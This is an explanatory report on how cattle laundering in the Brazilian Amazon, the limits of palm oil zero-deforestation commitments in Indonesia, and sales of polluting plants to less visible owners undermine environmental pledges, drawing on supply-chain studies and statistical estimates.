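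In a hypothetical example with two farms, a rancher clears 50 hectares of forest in 2015 and puts breeding cows on the new pasture. A calf born there stays until it is weaned at about nine months, the usual time on the birth ranch according to The Guardian (2025). The rancher then sells it to a neighbour, who last cleared forest in 2003. The neighbour fattens it and sells it to a committed packer. The packer compares the boundaries of the neighbour's ranch with the deforestation maps, finds no recent clearing and buys the animal.

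The packer has checked that ranch correctly but learned nothing about the cleared land the calf came from. The first rancher still earns money from the clearing. In a longer supply chain, the packer may not know where an animal spent most of its life. *The life and death of a 'laundered' cow in the Amazon rainforest* reports that cattle can spend up to 75 percent of their lives on indirect suppliers' ranches.

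Official records give only a partial account of where cattle come from. Ranchers need a transit permit each time they move cattle, mainly for disease control, but the permit covers a batch and doesn't identify individual animals. Once a neighbour mixes a calf from a deforested ranch with other cattle, the permits can't show which animals came from that ranch.

Breeders would sell calves to fatteners even if no agreement existed, so the sale in the example is laundering only if the first rancher intends to hide where the cattle came from. Ranchers told Gibbs, Munger and colleagues that laundering was common and accepted: "The cows are not embargoed, only the land."

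There is also statistical evidence of evasion. In *Can companies end deforestation?*, Levy (2022) tracked ranches in Pará from 2014 to 2020. Among ranches that sold directly to committed packers, those that cleared forest were significantly more likely than the others to switch to selling to these packers indirectly.

Another sign comes from live cattle exporters, which obtain 94 to 99 percent of their animals through indirect chains. In *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*, Zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues (2022) looked for land under a government embargo, which bars anyone from buying its products. For exporters with zero-deforestation commitments, embargoed land was 1.2 to 1.6 times as common among indirect suppliers as among direct ones. For Bull Log Trading, which had made no commitment, it was more common among direct suppliers. One company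 is weak evidence, but the difference is what one would expect if commitments push problem ranches further up the supply chain.

### How much clearing the packers miss

Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues used more than four million transit permits from 2013 to 2018 to map supply chains in Pará and the Amazon part of Mato Grosso. They matched 94,571 ranches to property boundaries, and 88 percent sold to a signatory slaughterhouse directly or through one other ranch. The study also covers what it calls unlisted properties, which belong to the owners of these ranches and are in the same municipality but don't appear on any permit.

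| Property | Forest cleared, 2009 to 2017 (hectares) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct suppliers | 176,512 | 19% |
| Direct suppliers' unlisted properties | 204,670 | 22% |
| Indirect suppliers | 315,222 | 34% |
| Indirect suppliers' unlisted properties | 224,556 | 24% |

Packers monitored only the properties in the first row, so they missed 81 percent of the clearing. This figure includes clearing on the unlisted properties, whether or not their cattle reached a packer. It is also incomplete, because the researchers could map only 38 percent of the indirect suppliers, compared with 64 percent of the direct ones.

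Before the agreements, direct suppliers were slightly more likely than indirect ones to have cleared forest (36 percent against 33). Afterwards, among ranches that still had forest in 2009, 28 percent of direct suppliers and 40 percent of indirect suppliers cleared some. Part of this reversal comes from ranches moving between the two groups. About 38 percent of the direct suppliers stopped selling directly before the end of the study, and the researchers then counted them as indirect suppliers. If packers dropped some of them for clearing forest, the direct group's clearing rate would be lower even if no ranch cleared less.

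The share of beef linked to deforestation depends heavily on how researchers count it. A study cited by zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues found potentially illegal deforestation behind 12 percent of beef exports from Mato Grosso and Pará when it considered only direct suppliers, and behind 48 percent when it added indirect ones. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues linked 80 percent of all the cattle that signatories slaughtered to deforestation, counting a direct supplier's entire herd if even one of the ranches it bought from had cleared forest.

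Counting animals instead of herds gives a much lower share. Direct suppliers with clearing on their own land sold 3.8 million of the roughly 27 million cattle that signatories slaughtered. The other direct suppliers bought 3.6 million cattle from ranches with clearing. Together these make up about 27 percent of the slaughter, excluding cattle from unlisted properties and ranches further up the chain. The 80 percent figure is higher largely because suppliers mix cattle from different ranches, so a packer that wanted to be certain of avoiding animals from ranches with clearing would have to refuse the whole herd.

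### Slaughterhouses outside the agreements

Instead of laundering cattle, a rancher can sell them to a slaughterhouse that has not signed an agreement. Mongabay's *Deforestation-free beef stymied by Brazil's unequal supply chain* (2021) reports that 100 of 160 plants in a study area in southeastern Pará had signed one, and that auditors had checked only 56 of those. Zu Ermgassen, Adami and colleagues estimate that plants outside the settlements still slaughter about a third of Pará's cattle. Their operators see little incentive to join, because signing brings scrutiny and legal risk.

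About 4 percent of cattle purchases by audited signatory plants were irregular, compared with about 52 percent at non-signatory plants, according to 2025 figures from prosecutors cited in *Industrial Activity, State Capacity, and Deforestation* (Da Mata, Dotta and Severnini, 2026). The audits cover direct suppliers, so the 4 percent doesn't show how many cattle from non-compliant ranches reached signatories through a compliant one.

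Levy estimates that signatories of either agreement bought 66 percent of the cattle slaughtered in Pará, Mato Grosso and Rondônia between 2010 and 2018. Signatories supplied 82 percent of the beef exported from the Amazon, but the domestic market made up 81 percent of demand between 2015 and 2017. Together, these figures imply that signatories supplied about 62 percent of the Amazon beef eaten in Brazil. This estimate is rough because the figures cover slightly different areas and years.

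Coverage of domestic beef is therefore lower, but not dramatically so, because the big packers' commitments apply to cattle for both Brazilian supermarkets and foreign customers. The uncovered third of the market is a larger problem because it can absorb a lot of cattle from newly cleared land. In Pará, Levy found that incomplete adoption weakened the agreements more than laundering did.

### What wider adoption could achieve

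Levy also estimated how the packers' local market share affects deforestation, in work that later became a journal article (Levy and colleagues, 2023). The study covers 243 municipalities in the three states from 2010 to 2018. Levy drew a circle around each slaughterhouse, with a radius based on how far its cattle usually travelled (169 kilometres on average), and calculated the G4 packers' share of each municipality's market. He then compared changes in this share within a municipality with clearing for pasture the following year, controlling for factors including cattle prices, fines and protected areas.

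In the model, moving from no G4 buyers to only G4 buyers changes deforestation by

e^(−0.721) − 1 = −0.51

or a 51 percent fall. Levy scales the effect in proportion to market share, so at the actual average share of roughly 30 percent the fall is about 15 percent. He also estimated what would have happened if the prosecutors' settlements had worked as well as the G4 agreement, and if every slaughterhouse had adopted an equally effective policy.

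| Scenario, 2010 to 2018 | Clearing avoided (km²) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| G4 agreement as it was | 7,000 ± 4,000 | 15% ± 8 |
| Settlements as effective as the G4 | 13,000 ± 7,000 | 27% ± 14 |
| All slaughterhouses as effective as the G4 | 24,000 ± 13,000 | about 50% ± 28 |

This result is more hopeful than the zero effect Alix-Garcia and Gibbs found, but they measured the average effect around all signatories' plants, while Levy measured whether forests did better as the G4 packers gained market share. Both findings could be right if the agreements mattered only where ranchers had few other buyers. Levy also counts all clearing for pasture in a municipality, including clearing by indirect suppliers, so laundering between neighbouring ranches can't inflate his estimate, though clearing that moved beyond the packers' usual buying areas still could.

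The third scenario is much less certain than the first. It extends the estimate well beyond the market shares that most municipalities had, and its margin of error runs from a 22 to a 78 percent reduction. Full adoption might work better than predicted, because ranchers could no longer turn to an uncommitted slaughterhouse, or worse, because every rancher who wanted to clear forest would then have a reason to launder cattle. The coverage data are also uncertain. The G4 share of Pará's market is 15 percent in Levy's thesis but 26 percent in the published article, as quoted by Re Soil Foundation (2023).

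Zu Ermgassen, Adami and colleagues credit the settlements with the 15 percent reduction, but Levy estimated that figure for the G4 agreement. In his data, municipalities had more deforestation when companies that had signed only a settlement held more of the market. He doesn't treat this as an effect of the settlements, since prosecutors targeted slaughterhouses in the areas with the most deforestation and many of these companies were slow to monitor their suppliers.

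Da Mata and colleagues studied about 170 slaughterhouse openings across Brazil between 1994 and 2019 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared municipalities within about 200 kilometres of a new plant with municipalities that did not yet have one nearby. A new plant normally led ranchers to expand pasture by about 1.5 percent of a municipality's area, partly by clearing forest. Where an existing slaughterhouse had signed a settlement, new plants raised cattle productivity without further forest loss. Ranchers there also seem to have received a higher price.

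This is good evidence that demand for cattle doesn't have to cause deforestation. But the evidence concerns the additional clearing that a new plant would cause, which the settlements could prevent without reducing the clearing already under way. The result is therefore compatible with the zero average effect in Alix-Garcia and Gibbs.

### Are indirect suppliers covered now?

As of 2025, the rules on indirect suppliers were mostly not applied in practice. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues report that slaughterhouses still routinely monitored only direct suppliers, and that the audits required by prosecutors checked only purchases from those suppliers. The monitoring rules for the settlements now include unlisted properties, but that requirement is on hold while a working group looks for ways to reduce fraud.

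In 2020 Minerva and other large packers set deadlines for extending monitoring to indirect suppliers. Minerva aimed to do so in the Amazon by 2021 and to eliminate illegality among all its South American suppliers, direct and indirect, by 2030. Two years after the announcement, zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues found that key details were still unclear, including the cutoff dates for clearing.

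Pará's government made a more ambitious promise in 2023, to trace all cattle in the state by 2026. The federal government has since announced a national system for tracing individual animals, on a much longer timeline. An ear tag that stays with an animal from birth would solve the mixing problem if officials could connect each tag to a mapped ranch. Existing records often lack that link. Pará requires transit permits to include the ranch's number in the property register, but in 2024 only about 20 percent did.

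Packers could make progress on monitoring indirect suppliers before every animal has a tag. Skidmore, Barrozo and colleagues (2024), in *Cattle supply chain fidelity in the Brazilian Amazon*, calculate that monitoring these suppliers would require checking about ten times as many transactions. However, the largest 1 percent of direct suppliers sell nearly half of the cattle that signatories buy, so checking where these ranches get their animals would cover much of the trade at much lower cost.

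Brazil's banks may have more influence over slaughterhouses with no brand to protect. Their federation adopted a rule, due to start in 2025, that requires slaughterhouses to trace and monitor both direct and indirect suppliers to obtain credit. If banks enforce it, even slaughterhouses that face little risk of a boycott could lose their loans.

Even complete tracing would miss much of the deforestation. According to zu Ermgassen, Adami and colleagues, the best current methods can connect only 29 percent of it to a specific cattle supply chain. Some of the rest is on unregistered ranches or on properties with inconsistent records. Other owners put cattle on public forest land mainly because it is a cheap way to claim the land. Packers have little influence over owners who would clear the forest even if no one bought their cattle.

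Better tracing could also make reshuffling easier. With ear tags, a packer could pick out the clean animals in a mixed herd. If the 27 percent count is roughly right, most of the cattle that signatories slaughter would already qualify as clean. Less than 30 percent of Brazil's beef is exported, so packers could probably fill every foreign order without any rancher changing anything, and sell the remaining beef at home. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues warn against splitting the trade this way. To avoid it, Brazilian retailers and the slaughterhouses that supply them would also have to refuse cattle from newly cleared land.

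## Palm oil from Indonesia

Brazilian meatpackers know which ranch delivered an animal, but palm oil refiners often don't know which farms grew the fruit, because mills press fruit from many growers together and no one can separate the oil afterwards. Refiners nevertheless promised to keep oil from cleared forest out of their supply, and the promise covered most of the industry. Clearing has since fallen by more than 90 percent in plantations linked to these companies. It fell about as far in plantations linked to companies that made no promise, so it is hard to say what the promise achieved.

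### From plantation to brand

Indonesian companies grow oil palms on large licensed estates called concessions, and independent farmers produce roughly 40 percent of the country's palm oil. Mills usually have to process the fruit within about 24 hours of harvest. Many small farmers sell to a village collector, who combines fruit from several farms. According to Mongabay, the mill typically records the collector's name but often has little information about the farms. The mill crushes the mixed fruit and sells the crude palm oil to a refinery, which supplies the makers of food, soap and cosmetics.

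The palm oil supply chain is narrowest at the refineries. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, counted 2,644 concessions and 1,222 mills but only 75 refineries, which belong to 32 company groups. The average group buys from 138 mills a year, so a refiner's purchasing rule can affect many growers.

Campaigners first targeted consumer brands. In 2010 Greenpeace attacked Nestlé over the palm oil in its KitKat bars, and that year Unilever told its suppliers not to buy from Darmex Agro, one of Indonesia's 20 largest palm oil companies. The brands passed the demand on to refiners. The first companies published no-deforestation pledges in 2011 and 2012, and most others followed in 2013 and 2014. By 2018 all the companies with pledges in Stigler and colleagues' data were carrying them out. No deforestation, no peat, no exploitation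 (NDPE) policies covered 74 percent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia in November 2017 and about 83 percent by 2020.

Campaign groups still do much of the policing. Mighty Earth, an American group, looks for new clearings on satellite images and alerts more than two dozen large palm oil companies. It then presses traders to suspend the supplier, often within 48 hours. The companies' own checks are weaker. An analysis by the research firm Sustainalytics, cited by Mongabay, found that 65 percent of 17 major companies did not regularly audit their suppliers.

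### A grower that lost its customers

Austindo Nusantara Jaya, a grower listed on the Indonesian stock exchange, had 51,000 hectares of oil palm at the end of 2017. It also owned two companies in West Papua whose concessions were still largely forest. Greenomics, a Jakarta group, analysed satellite photographs and found that both companies had started clearing forest, according to the campaign website awasMIFEE. The main traders with NDPE policies stopped buying from the grower.

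Aidenvironment's *Leakage Risks in India* (2018), written for the research partnership Chain Reaction Research, used the grower's quarterly accounts to identify its new customers. Gokul Agro Resources, an Indian refiner that published no sustainability criteria for palm oil, bought $46 million of the grower's oil in 2017, which made up 29 percent of the grower's revenue. In the first half of 2018, 55 percent of revenue came from a refinery in Indonesia owned by the Indian group Allana/IFFCO, which had no NDPE policy either. The grower said later that year that it had ended its sales commitment to this refinery.

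Losing the committed traders did not stop the clearing. In 2018 one of the two West Papua companies cleared about 1,400 hectares in a single block, around half of it primary forest. Selling the oil to different buyers was reshuffling rather than leakage in the strict sense, because the grower was clearing forest before the traders left and there is no sign that it cleared more because they left. But the new buyers made exclusion much less costly for the grower, though how much less depends on whether they paid a lower price than the old ones, which Aidenvironment does not report.

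In March 2025, a subsidiary of First Resources, a Singapore palm oil company, agreed to buy 91.2 percent of the grower for $329.8 million, according to The Straits Times' *First Resources unit inks deal for $439.4 million stake* (2025). First Resources announced the completed purchase in *Completion of the Acquisition of PT Austindo Nusantara Jaya, Tbk*.

Under its new owner, the grower sold both West Papua companies to PT Harmoni Agri Mandiri for 405.6 billion rupiah (about $24 million). Palm Oil Magazine's *ANJT Divests Two Subsidiaries Worth IDR 405.6 Billion* (2025) reports that the sale was meant to strengthen the company's finances and let it concentrate on its core business. First Resources' *Sustainability Report 2025* leaves out the sold operations.

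Auriga Nusantara's review of plantation licences in West Papua, *Laporan Hasil Evaluasi Perizinan Perkebunan Kelapa Sawit Provinsi Papua Barat*, lists about 26,100 hectares of forest in one of the concessions sold and 14,200 in the other. If most of that forest is still standing, its future depends on a new owner that was not the subject of the traders' original complaint. The sale left First Resources with a cleaner set of plantations but did not itself protect any forest.

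### India as a replacement market

Two other growers found new buyers in India. Darmex Agro shipped 110,000 tonnes of crude palm oil there in the first half of 2017, seven years after Unilever dropped it. Sawit Sumbermas Sarana earned 18 percent of its 2017 revenue from a Singapore trader that was a large supplier to India. Chain Reaction Research calculated that refiners without NDPE policies took 58 percent of India's crude palm oil imports in the first eight months of 2018, and called India a large "leakage" market.

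The 58 percent figure measures buyers' policies, and a refiner without a policy can still buy oil from a grower who clears no land. Counting by exporter gives a lower figure. In the first half of 2017, companies without an effective NDPE policy supplied 33 percent of the crude palm oil that Indonesia sold to India. Two of them, Torganda and Incasi Raya, supplied 10 percent each, and the main committed traders were still buying from both. Darmex Agro, Sawit Sumbermas Sarana and Austindo Nusantara Jaya, which most committed traders had dropped, supplied only about 6 percent, although India was an important market for them.

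Pakistan had a similar lack of local policies, but most of its palm oil was covered by exporters' policies that its own buyers had not asked for. None of its processors had an NDPE policy, but 81 percent of its palm oil imports in the first nine months of 2018 came from exporters that did. Oil from companies without policies could also reach brands that had them. Unilever and PepsiCo both named Emami Agrotech, the largest Indian importer without a policy, as a supplier.

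The 58 percent figure describes the trade in 2018, and there seems to be no recent count to show whether it still holds. India's share of Indonesia's palm oil exports fell from 29 percent in 2013 to 12 percent in 2022, though India was again the largest export market in 2024.

### Who uses the oil

The best data on these markets come from Trase, a project of the Stockholm Environment Institute and Global Canopy that maps commodity supply chains. Trase's *Indonesia makes progress towards zero palm oil deforestation* reports that exporters with zero-deforestation commitments handled 97 percent of the palm oil going to the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2020. But those markets bought only 9 percent of Indonesia's production. For 2022, Benedict and Heilmayr (2024), in *Trase*, put the two figures at 98 percent and 9 percent.

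The commitments cover much more palm oil than America and Europe buy. Companies with commitments traded over 85 percent of palm oil exports, and Indonesia exported about 60 percent of its production in 2020. These figures imply that committed exporters handled about half of production, more than five times the amount that went to America and Europe. This wide coverage is the main advantage of putting the rule on refiners, who generally apply it to all their suppliers, whoever the final customer is.

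The advantage depends on a few large companies continuing to dominate the trade. The four biggest exporters (Wilmar, Sinar Mas, Musim Mas and Royal Golden Eagle) handled 68 percent of exports in 2015, 59 percent in 2020 and 52 percent in 2024. Three smaller groups grew from less than 5 percent of exports in 2018 to more than 10 percent in 2020 and sold almost entirely to Asia and Africa. All three had commitments, but none published a list of its mills in 2020, and their oil had 1.7 times the deforestation risk of other exports.

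Indonesia has become the largest market for its own palm oil. Domestic use rose from 32 percent of production in 2018 to 40 percent in 2020 and 44 percent in 2022. By 2024 it was more than half, according to SEI's *Two-thirds of palm oil deforestation in Indonesia linked to domestic demand* (2026). In 2022, over half of the oil used domestically went to makers of biodiesel and of oleochemicals, which are ingredients in products such as soap. These figures somewhat overstate domestic consumption, because Trase counts all processing in Indonesia as domestic use and companies export about 30 percent of the biodiesel and oleochemicals they make.

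In 2023 and 2024, Indonesia's domestic market accounted for two-thirds of the deforestation that Trase links to the country's palm oil. Eco-Business' *Domestic demand eclipses exports in Indonesia's palm oil deforestation* puts the domestic share at 629,000 hectares of "deforestation exposure", nine times the figure for exports to India. The domestic figure is far larger than the area of forest cleared for palm oil in those two years because the measure includes past clearing on the land where the oil was grown. If domestic users took slightly more than half of the oil, each tonne they used had almost twice the exposure of an exported tonne.

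Domestic demand appears to have grown mainly because of the government's biodiesel policy, which would have raised it even without the campaigns, so the growth is not leakage from them. But it gives growers who lose a foreign customer somewhere else to sell. It is unclear how much of the domestic supply comes under commitments, since committed refiners also sell at home. *Indonesia* (Chandra, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure of coverage that includes only exports, and SEI calls for better reporting on domestic buyers in its press release.

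### Did the commitments reduce clearing?

Stigler and colleagues used records that earlier researchers lacked, showing which mills belonged to or supplied which companies from 2018 to 2020. They linked each plantation to the group that owns the mill it supplies and, separately, to the refiners that buy the most from that mill. They counted a company as committed only if its zero-deforestation commitment applied to all its suppliers.

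Commitments cover 46 percent of the linked concessions when links are based on ownership, but 86 percent when they are based on sales. Only 48 percent of concessions have the same status under both methods. A sales link between a mill and a refiner has only a 47 percent chance of lasting from one year to the next.

The researchers then compared clearing for industrial oil palm before the pledges with clearing once companies were fully applying them. The table shows the percentage of remaining forest that growers cleared each year.

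| | Committed, by ownership | Uncommitted, by ownership | Committed, by sales | Uncommitted, by sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plantations | 328 | 164 | 204 | 27 |
| 2001 to 2012 | 7.10% | 7.12% | 8.42% | 9.56% |
| 2018 to 2020 | 0.48% | 0.62% | 0.42% | 1.06% |
| Change (points) | −6.63 | −6.50 | −8.00 | −8.50 |

By ownership, the difference-in-differences estimate is

(−6.63) − (−6.50) = −0.13

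or −0.12 before rounding, with a standard error of 0.67. By sales it is +0.49, with a standard error of 1.44. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Companies largely kept their commitments. Only about 3 percent of committed plantations cleared more than 1 percent of their original forest a year, and together the committed plantations cleared about 7,000 hectares in the three years. But this does not show that the commitments reduced clearing, since plantations without one did almost as well.

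The ownership result is more reliable than the sales result. The two ownership groups had followed similar trends before the pledges, and the result held in most of the many checks, including separate estimates for each island and different choices of period. The sales comparison includes only 27 uncommitted plantations, which had followed a different trend from the start.

Another possible bias would favour the commitments. When a trader drops a grower for clearing forest, as happened to Austindo Nusantara Jaya, that grower's plantations move into the uncommitted group. This makes the committed group look better even if no one clears less. Stigler and colleagues show that their method would then overstate the benefit of the commitments, yet they still found no benefit.

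The result is less precise than the words "no additionality" in the paper's title suggest. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ownership estimate runs from a reduction of about 1.4 percentage points to an increase of about 1.2. At the favourable end, commitments would explain roughly a fifth of the fall in clearing. Because uncommitted plantations were clearing only 0.62 percent of their forest a year, a commitment that halved this rate would lower it by just 0.3 points, an effect the study could easily miss. The study does rule out that the commitments explain most of the overall fall in clearing, unless they also influenced growers they did not cover.

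### Why clearing fell everywhere

Stigler and colleagues offer three explanations for the general decline. The first is that little forest was left to clear. Many companies made their pledges after most of the clearing was done. Between 2001 and 2012, committed plantations lost half of their forest and uncommitted plantations lost 54 percent, which left forest on only 11 percent of the committed area and 10 percent of the uncommitted area.

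Palm oil was also cheaper from 2018 to 2020 than in the earlier period, which made new planting less profitable. Prices began to rise in 2021, but clearing did not return to its old level. SEI reports that companies and farmers cleared about 32,000 hectares for palm oil in 2024, a year of record production. Low prices alone therefore look like a less convincing explanation for the drop in clearing than they did in 2020, although new plantations take time to plan.

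The third explanation is government policy. Indonesia stopped issuing new concessions in primary forest and on peatland in 2011, banned the clearing of deep peat in 2016 and suspended new oil palm permits from 2018 to 2021. Critics point to loopholes and poor enforcement. The study covers only existing concessions, so the bans on new ones can't directly explain why clearing fell. They may have mattered more by keeping companies out of forest that a commitment could have protected.

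### Leakage, or imitation?

Stigler and colleagues doubt that the commitments caused much direct leakage, for two reasons. Companies typically applied them to all their operations, in Indonesia and abroad, so they could not simply shift purchases to a country or subsidiary the commitments didn't cover. And if the commitments hardly reduced clearing, they can't have made palm oil scarce enough to encourage others to clear land.

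The table gives some further support, because leakage from committed to uncommitted plantations would have made the commitments look effective, and they do not look effective in the ownership comparison. This argument applies only to plantations in the study, not to farmers outside the concessions or growers whom the researchers couldn't link to a mill.

Boosting effects could have hidden a real benefit. In a hypothetical case, committed and uncommitted growers would both have cleared 2 percent of their forest a year if no company had made a commitment. The commitments reduce this to 0.5 percent in the plantations they cover. Uncommitted growers also cut back to 0.5 percent after seeing what happened to others who cleared forest. The commitments would then have prevented three-quarters of the clearing in both groups, but comparing the two groups would give an estimated effect of zero.

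Stigler and colleagues consider this plausible because trading relationships change often. A grower who sells to an uncommitted refiner this year may need to sell to a committed one next year, and clearing forest could prevent that. Pressure from campaign groups may also influence companies that have no commitment. Austindo Nusantara Jaya is a counterexample, since it kept clearing forest after committed traders stopped buying from it. But it had forest worth clearing and replacement buyers, and growers lacking either might have been more cautious.

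To test for this, the researchers repeated the comparison with plantations they could not link to a committed company, which should be less exposed to such effects. Some versions of this comparison again found no effect. Others found a large one, but there the two groups had been on different trends before the pledges, so the result isn't credible. Boosting therefore remains possible, but nobody has shown how large any such effect was.

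### Why committed exporters looked cleaner

In 2022 Trase found that each tonne of palm oil from committed exporters had only 70 percent of the deforestation risk of a tonne from other exporters. This appears to contradict the 2026 study, which found no additional effect. Robert Heilmayr, who led the 2022 research and also worked on the 2026 study, called the 2022 result the "first clear evidence of a link" between commitments and lower risk, according to SEI.

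The two findings are compatible, partly because they are based on different measures. Trase's *Indonesia* (2025) describes a measure that adds up ten years of clearing and assumes a three-year gap between clearing and the first harvest. On this basis, oil harvested in 2020 carries the risk from forest that growers cleared between about 2008 and 2017. Most of that clearing happened before companies were fully applying their commitments. An exporter could lower its measured risk by buying from older plantations, even if no grower changed anything.

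Trase also compared exporters with each other at a single point in time, while Stigler and colleagues examined whether the difference had changed. Stigler and colleagues' sales figures show less clearing among committed refiners' suppliers in 2018 to 2020, at 0.42 percent compared with 1.06 percent among other suppliers. But the committed refiners' suppliers had also cleared less before 2013, so their lower rate alone is not evidence that the commitments helped.

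More recent data show no advantage for committed exporters. For 2021 and 2022, Benedict and Heilmayr found statistically similar rates of yearly clearing, with 0.27 hectares per 1,000 tonnes of palm oil among committed exporters and 0.23 among the others. The rate for the whole industry in 2012 was 8.7.

### Certification and the land nearby

Certification gives a different result, with both a measurable benefit and measurable leakage. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), the industry's main certification body, certifies about a fifth of the world's palm oil and has prohibited clearing land with high conservation value since 2005. Stigler and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which certification reduced deforestation in Indonesia, though mainly in plantations that had little forest left.

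Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020) studied deforestation around the certified plantations. According to Stigler and colleagues' summary of the study, leakage offset the reductions in deforestation, as clearing moved to land outside Indonesia's State Forest, the area the government officially classes as forest land. Outside concessions, being close to a certified mill was associated with less clearing in some land zones and more in others, so certification seems to have caused both boosting and leakage.

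The difference may arise because certification applies to particular plantations, so a mill or its owner can still look for fruit elsewhere. A commitment that covers every supplier allows less of this. However, the 2020 study also shows a gap in the evidence on commitments. Stigler and colleagues measured clearing only inside concessions, so they could not have detected leakage onto surrounding land. They acknowledge this and point to growing concern about clearing outside concessions by large companies, medium-sized growers without permits and smallholders.

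A rough comparison suggests that most clearing happened outside the plantations in the committed group. Those plantations accounted for about 7,000 hectares of clearing between 2018 and 2020, or some 2,300 a year, while Trase put clearing for palm oil across Indonesia at about 45,000 hectares a year. The committed companies' true share of the clearing is probably higher, because the researchers could link only 56 percent of concessions to a mill.

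### Clearing in 2024 and 2025

The mapping group TheTreeMap found that growers cleared 30,956 hectares of forest for palm oil in 2024 and 31,073 in 2025. These totals combine land inside and outside concessions, so they don't show whether clearing has moved from one to the other. Phil Aikman of Mighty Earth told Mongabay that the decline over the past decade was mainly in large-scale clearing. Campaigners are now more concerned about smallholders' fruit, mills that buy from outside suppliers, and companies with hidden owners.

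Mighty Earth linked the First Borneo Group to concessions in Indonesian Borneo that lost more than 3,600 hectares of forest between 2023 and 2025. In some of these areas the group has no mill of its own and sells its fruit to other companies' mills, in one case more than 350 kilometres away. A refiner that checks only the land around its suppliers' mills would have missed plantations that far away. After campaigners presented the evidence, some mills said they would stop buying from the group.

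The ownership of plantation companies is harder to trace than the origin of palm fruit. TheTreeMap attributes about a third of the clearing for palm oil in 2025 to companies it links to Indonesia's Fangiono family, and nearly 70 percent of that clearing was in Papua. First Resources, which bought Austindo Nusantara Jaya, is among the companies linked to the family. In 2021 campaign groups complained to the RSPO that First Resources had not disclosed its relationship with other companies in this network. The RSPO dismissed the complaint in 2025 and ruled that First Resources had not broken its membership rules.

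Clearing for palm oil across Papua rose from 3,600 hectares in 2024 to 7,300 in 2025. If both sets of figures count clearing in the same way, companies linked to the Fangiono family did nearly all of it. Papua's increase would then reflect one network expanding more than many unbranded growers filling a gap. The national total hardly changed, so clearing must have fallen elsewhere, but this doesn't show that commitments in Borneo or Sumatra pushed it to Papua, which also had more forest left to clear.

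NDPE policies usually apply only to palm oil, so owners can clear forest for another crop and still sell palm oil to committed buyers. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) ranked concessions by clearing in the first half of 2025. A sugar cane concession in Papua, which EIA also links to the Fangiono family, cleared the most, at 1,476 hectares. Unilever and Hershey have started to judge suppliers on clearing for any commodity, but most buyers have not.

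Palm oil now accounts for a small share of Indonesia's deforestation. Mongabay's *Deforestation is surging in Indonesia* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Auriga Nusantara that more than 430,000 hectares were cleared for all purposes in 2025, 66 percent more than in 2024. Palm oil accounted for about 7 percent of the area cleared.

The commitments may soon face a harder test. Oil palm concessions still contain 2.4 million hectares of intact forest. Hanung (2026) reports in *Biodiesel push risks reviving palm oil deforestation* that Indonesia wants to raise the share of palm oil in its biodiesel and is considering turning millions of hectares of "degraded forests" into plantations. Stigler and colleagues expect commitments to make more difference when growers have stronger reasons to clear forest. But a biodiesel mandate creates demand that does not depend on a brand's reputation,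 so the commitments would protect forest only where growers still need to sell to committed refiners.

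## Polluting plants and oil fields sold to less visible owners

When Austindo Nusantara Jaya sold its two West Papua companies, the forest passed to a new owner. Companies elsewhere do much the same with factories and oil fields. When a listed company under pressure over its pollution sells a plant, its reported emissions fall, but a private or state-owned buyer that few people have heard of keeps the plant running.

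Suppose a listed company owns two plants, one emitting 40 tonnes of a pollutant a year and the other 60. It sells the dirtier plant and reports a 60 percent cut. If the buyer changes nothing, the two plants still emit 100 tonnes between them, and the sale is a kind of reshuffling in which plants change hands instead of goods. If the buyer lets the plant's emissions rise to 75 tonnes when the seller would have held them at 60, the sale has added 15 tonnes, which is leakage in the strict sense if campaign pressure caused the sale. Even if the plant's emissions don't rise, the sale may prevent a cut that the campaign would have won, and emissions records can't show this loss. Without a buyer, the old owner might have given in and cut the plant's emissions to 45 tonnes.

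### American factories before and after a sale

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales of polluting industrial plants from 2000 to 2020. Their pollution figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Plants with at least ten employees in certain industries must report their releases of some 600 toxic chemicals to the agency each year, for each chemical whose amount is above a threshold.

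The researchers tracked each chemical at each plant in pounds and relative to output, so that a plant would not look cleaner just because it produced less. They then used difference-in-differences to compare plants that were sold with plants that weren't. One version of the comparison matched each sold plant with never-sold plants in the same industry and state.

Pollution at the sold plants changed no differently from pollution at the others. The new owners also did no more or less to prevent, recycle or treat waste. The combined pollution of sellers and buyers did not fall, as it would have if sellers had kept the plants they could clean up and sold the rest, or if buyers had cut back at their other plants. In the working paper, Duchin and colleagues also checked whether companies were selling plants that would soon have closed anyway. Sales at the sold plants had grown as fast as at other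 plants before the deal, and the sold plants survived as long afterwards.

These results undercut the sellers' environmental claims, but they also count against two common worries about such sales. Pollution did not rise on average after a sale, as would be expected if less visible owners generally ran plants worse. Nor did the plants that companies kept improve on average relative to those they sold, as would be expected if selling a plant removed the chance to pressure its owner. Judged by the sellers' own accounts, the leakage rate was about 100 percent, but the sales did not measurably increase pollution.

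The average could hide large changes at ordinary plants, because a few huge polluters dominate the data. The average release of one chemical by one plant was 16,893 pounds a year, while the median was only 483. Duchin and colleagues calculate that their test could detect a change of 2 to 3 percent of a standard deviation. Even if the standard deviation were no larger than the average release (it is probably several times larger), 3 percent of it would be about 500 pounds, more than the median release. The result is therefore mainly about the biggest polluters.

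### Who bought the plants, and what the sellers gained

Duchin and colleagues combined several signs of pressure into one index, including pension fund holdings, coverage by rating agencies, local politics and past environmental incidents. When the index rose by one standard deviation, a company became 54 percent more likely to sell a polluting plant. Closures and efforts to reduce pollution also rose, by 9 to 31 percent, so some of the pressure probably did some good. Comparing these percentages may overstate the role of sales, because only about 0.3 percent of plants were sold in an average year, and a smaller percentage increase in a more common response could affect more plants.

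Buyers faced less pressure than sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held, 4.7 points less likely to have an environmental rating and 5.4 points more likely to have their headquarters in a Republican county. These differences are clear but modest. The first amounts to a net move from listed to private ownership in about one deal out of 18. The study also provides little evidence on private equity firms, which Duchin and colleagues excluded from their main sample, though adding financial buyers did not change the pollution result.

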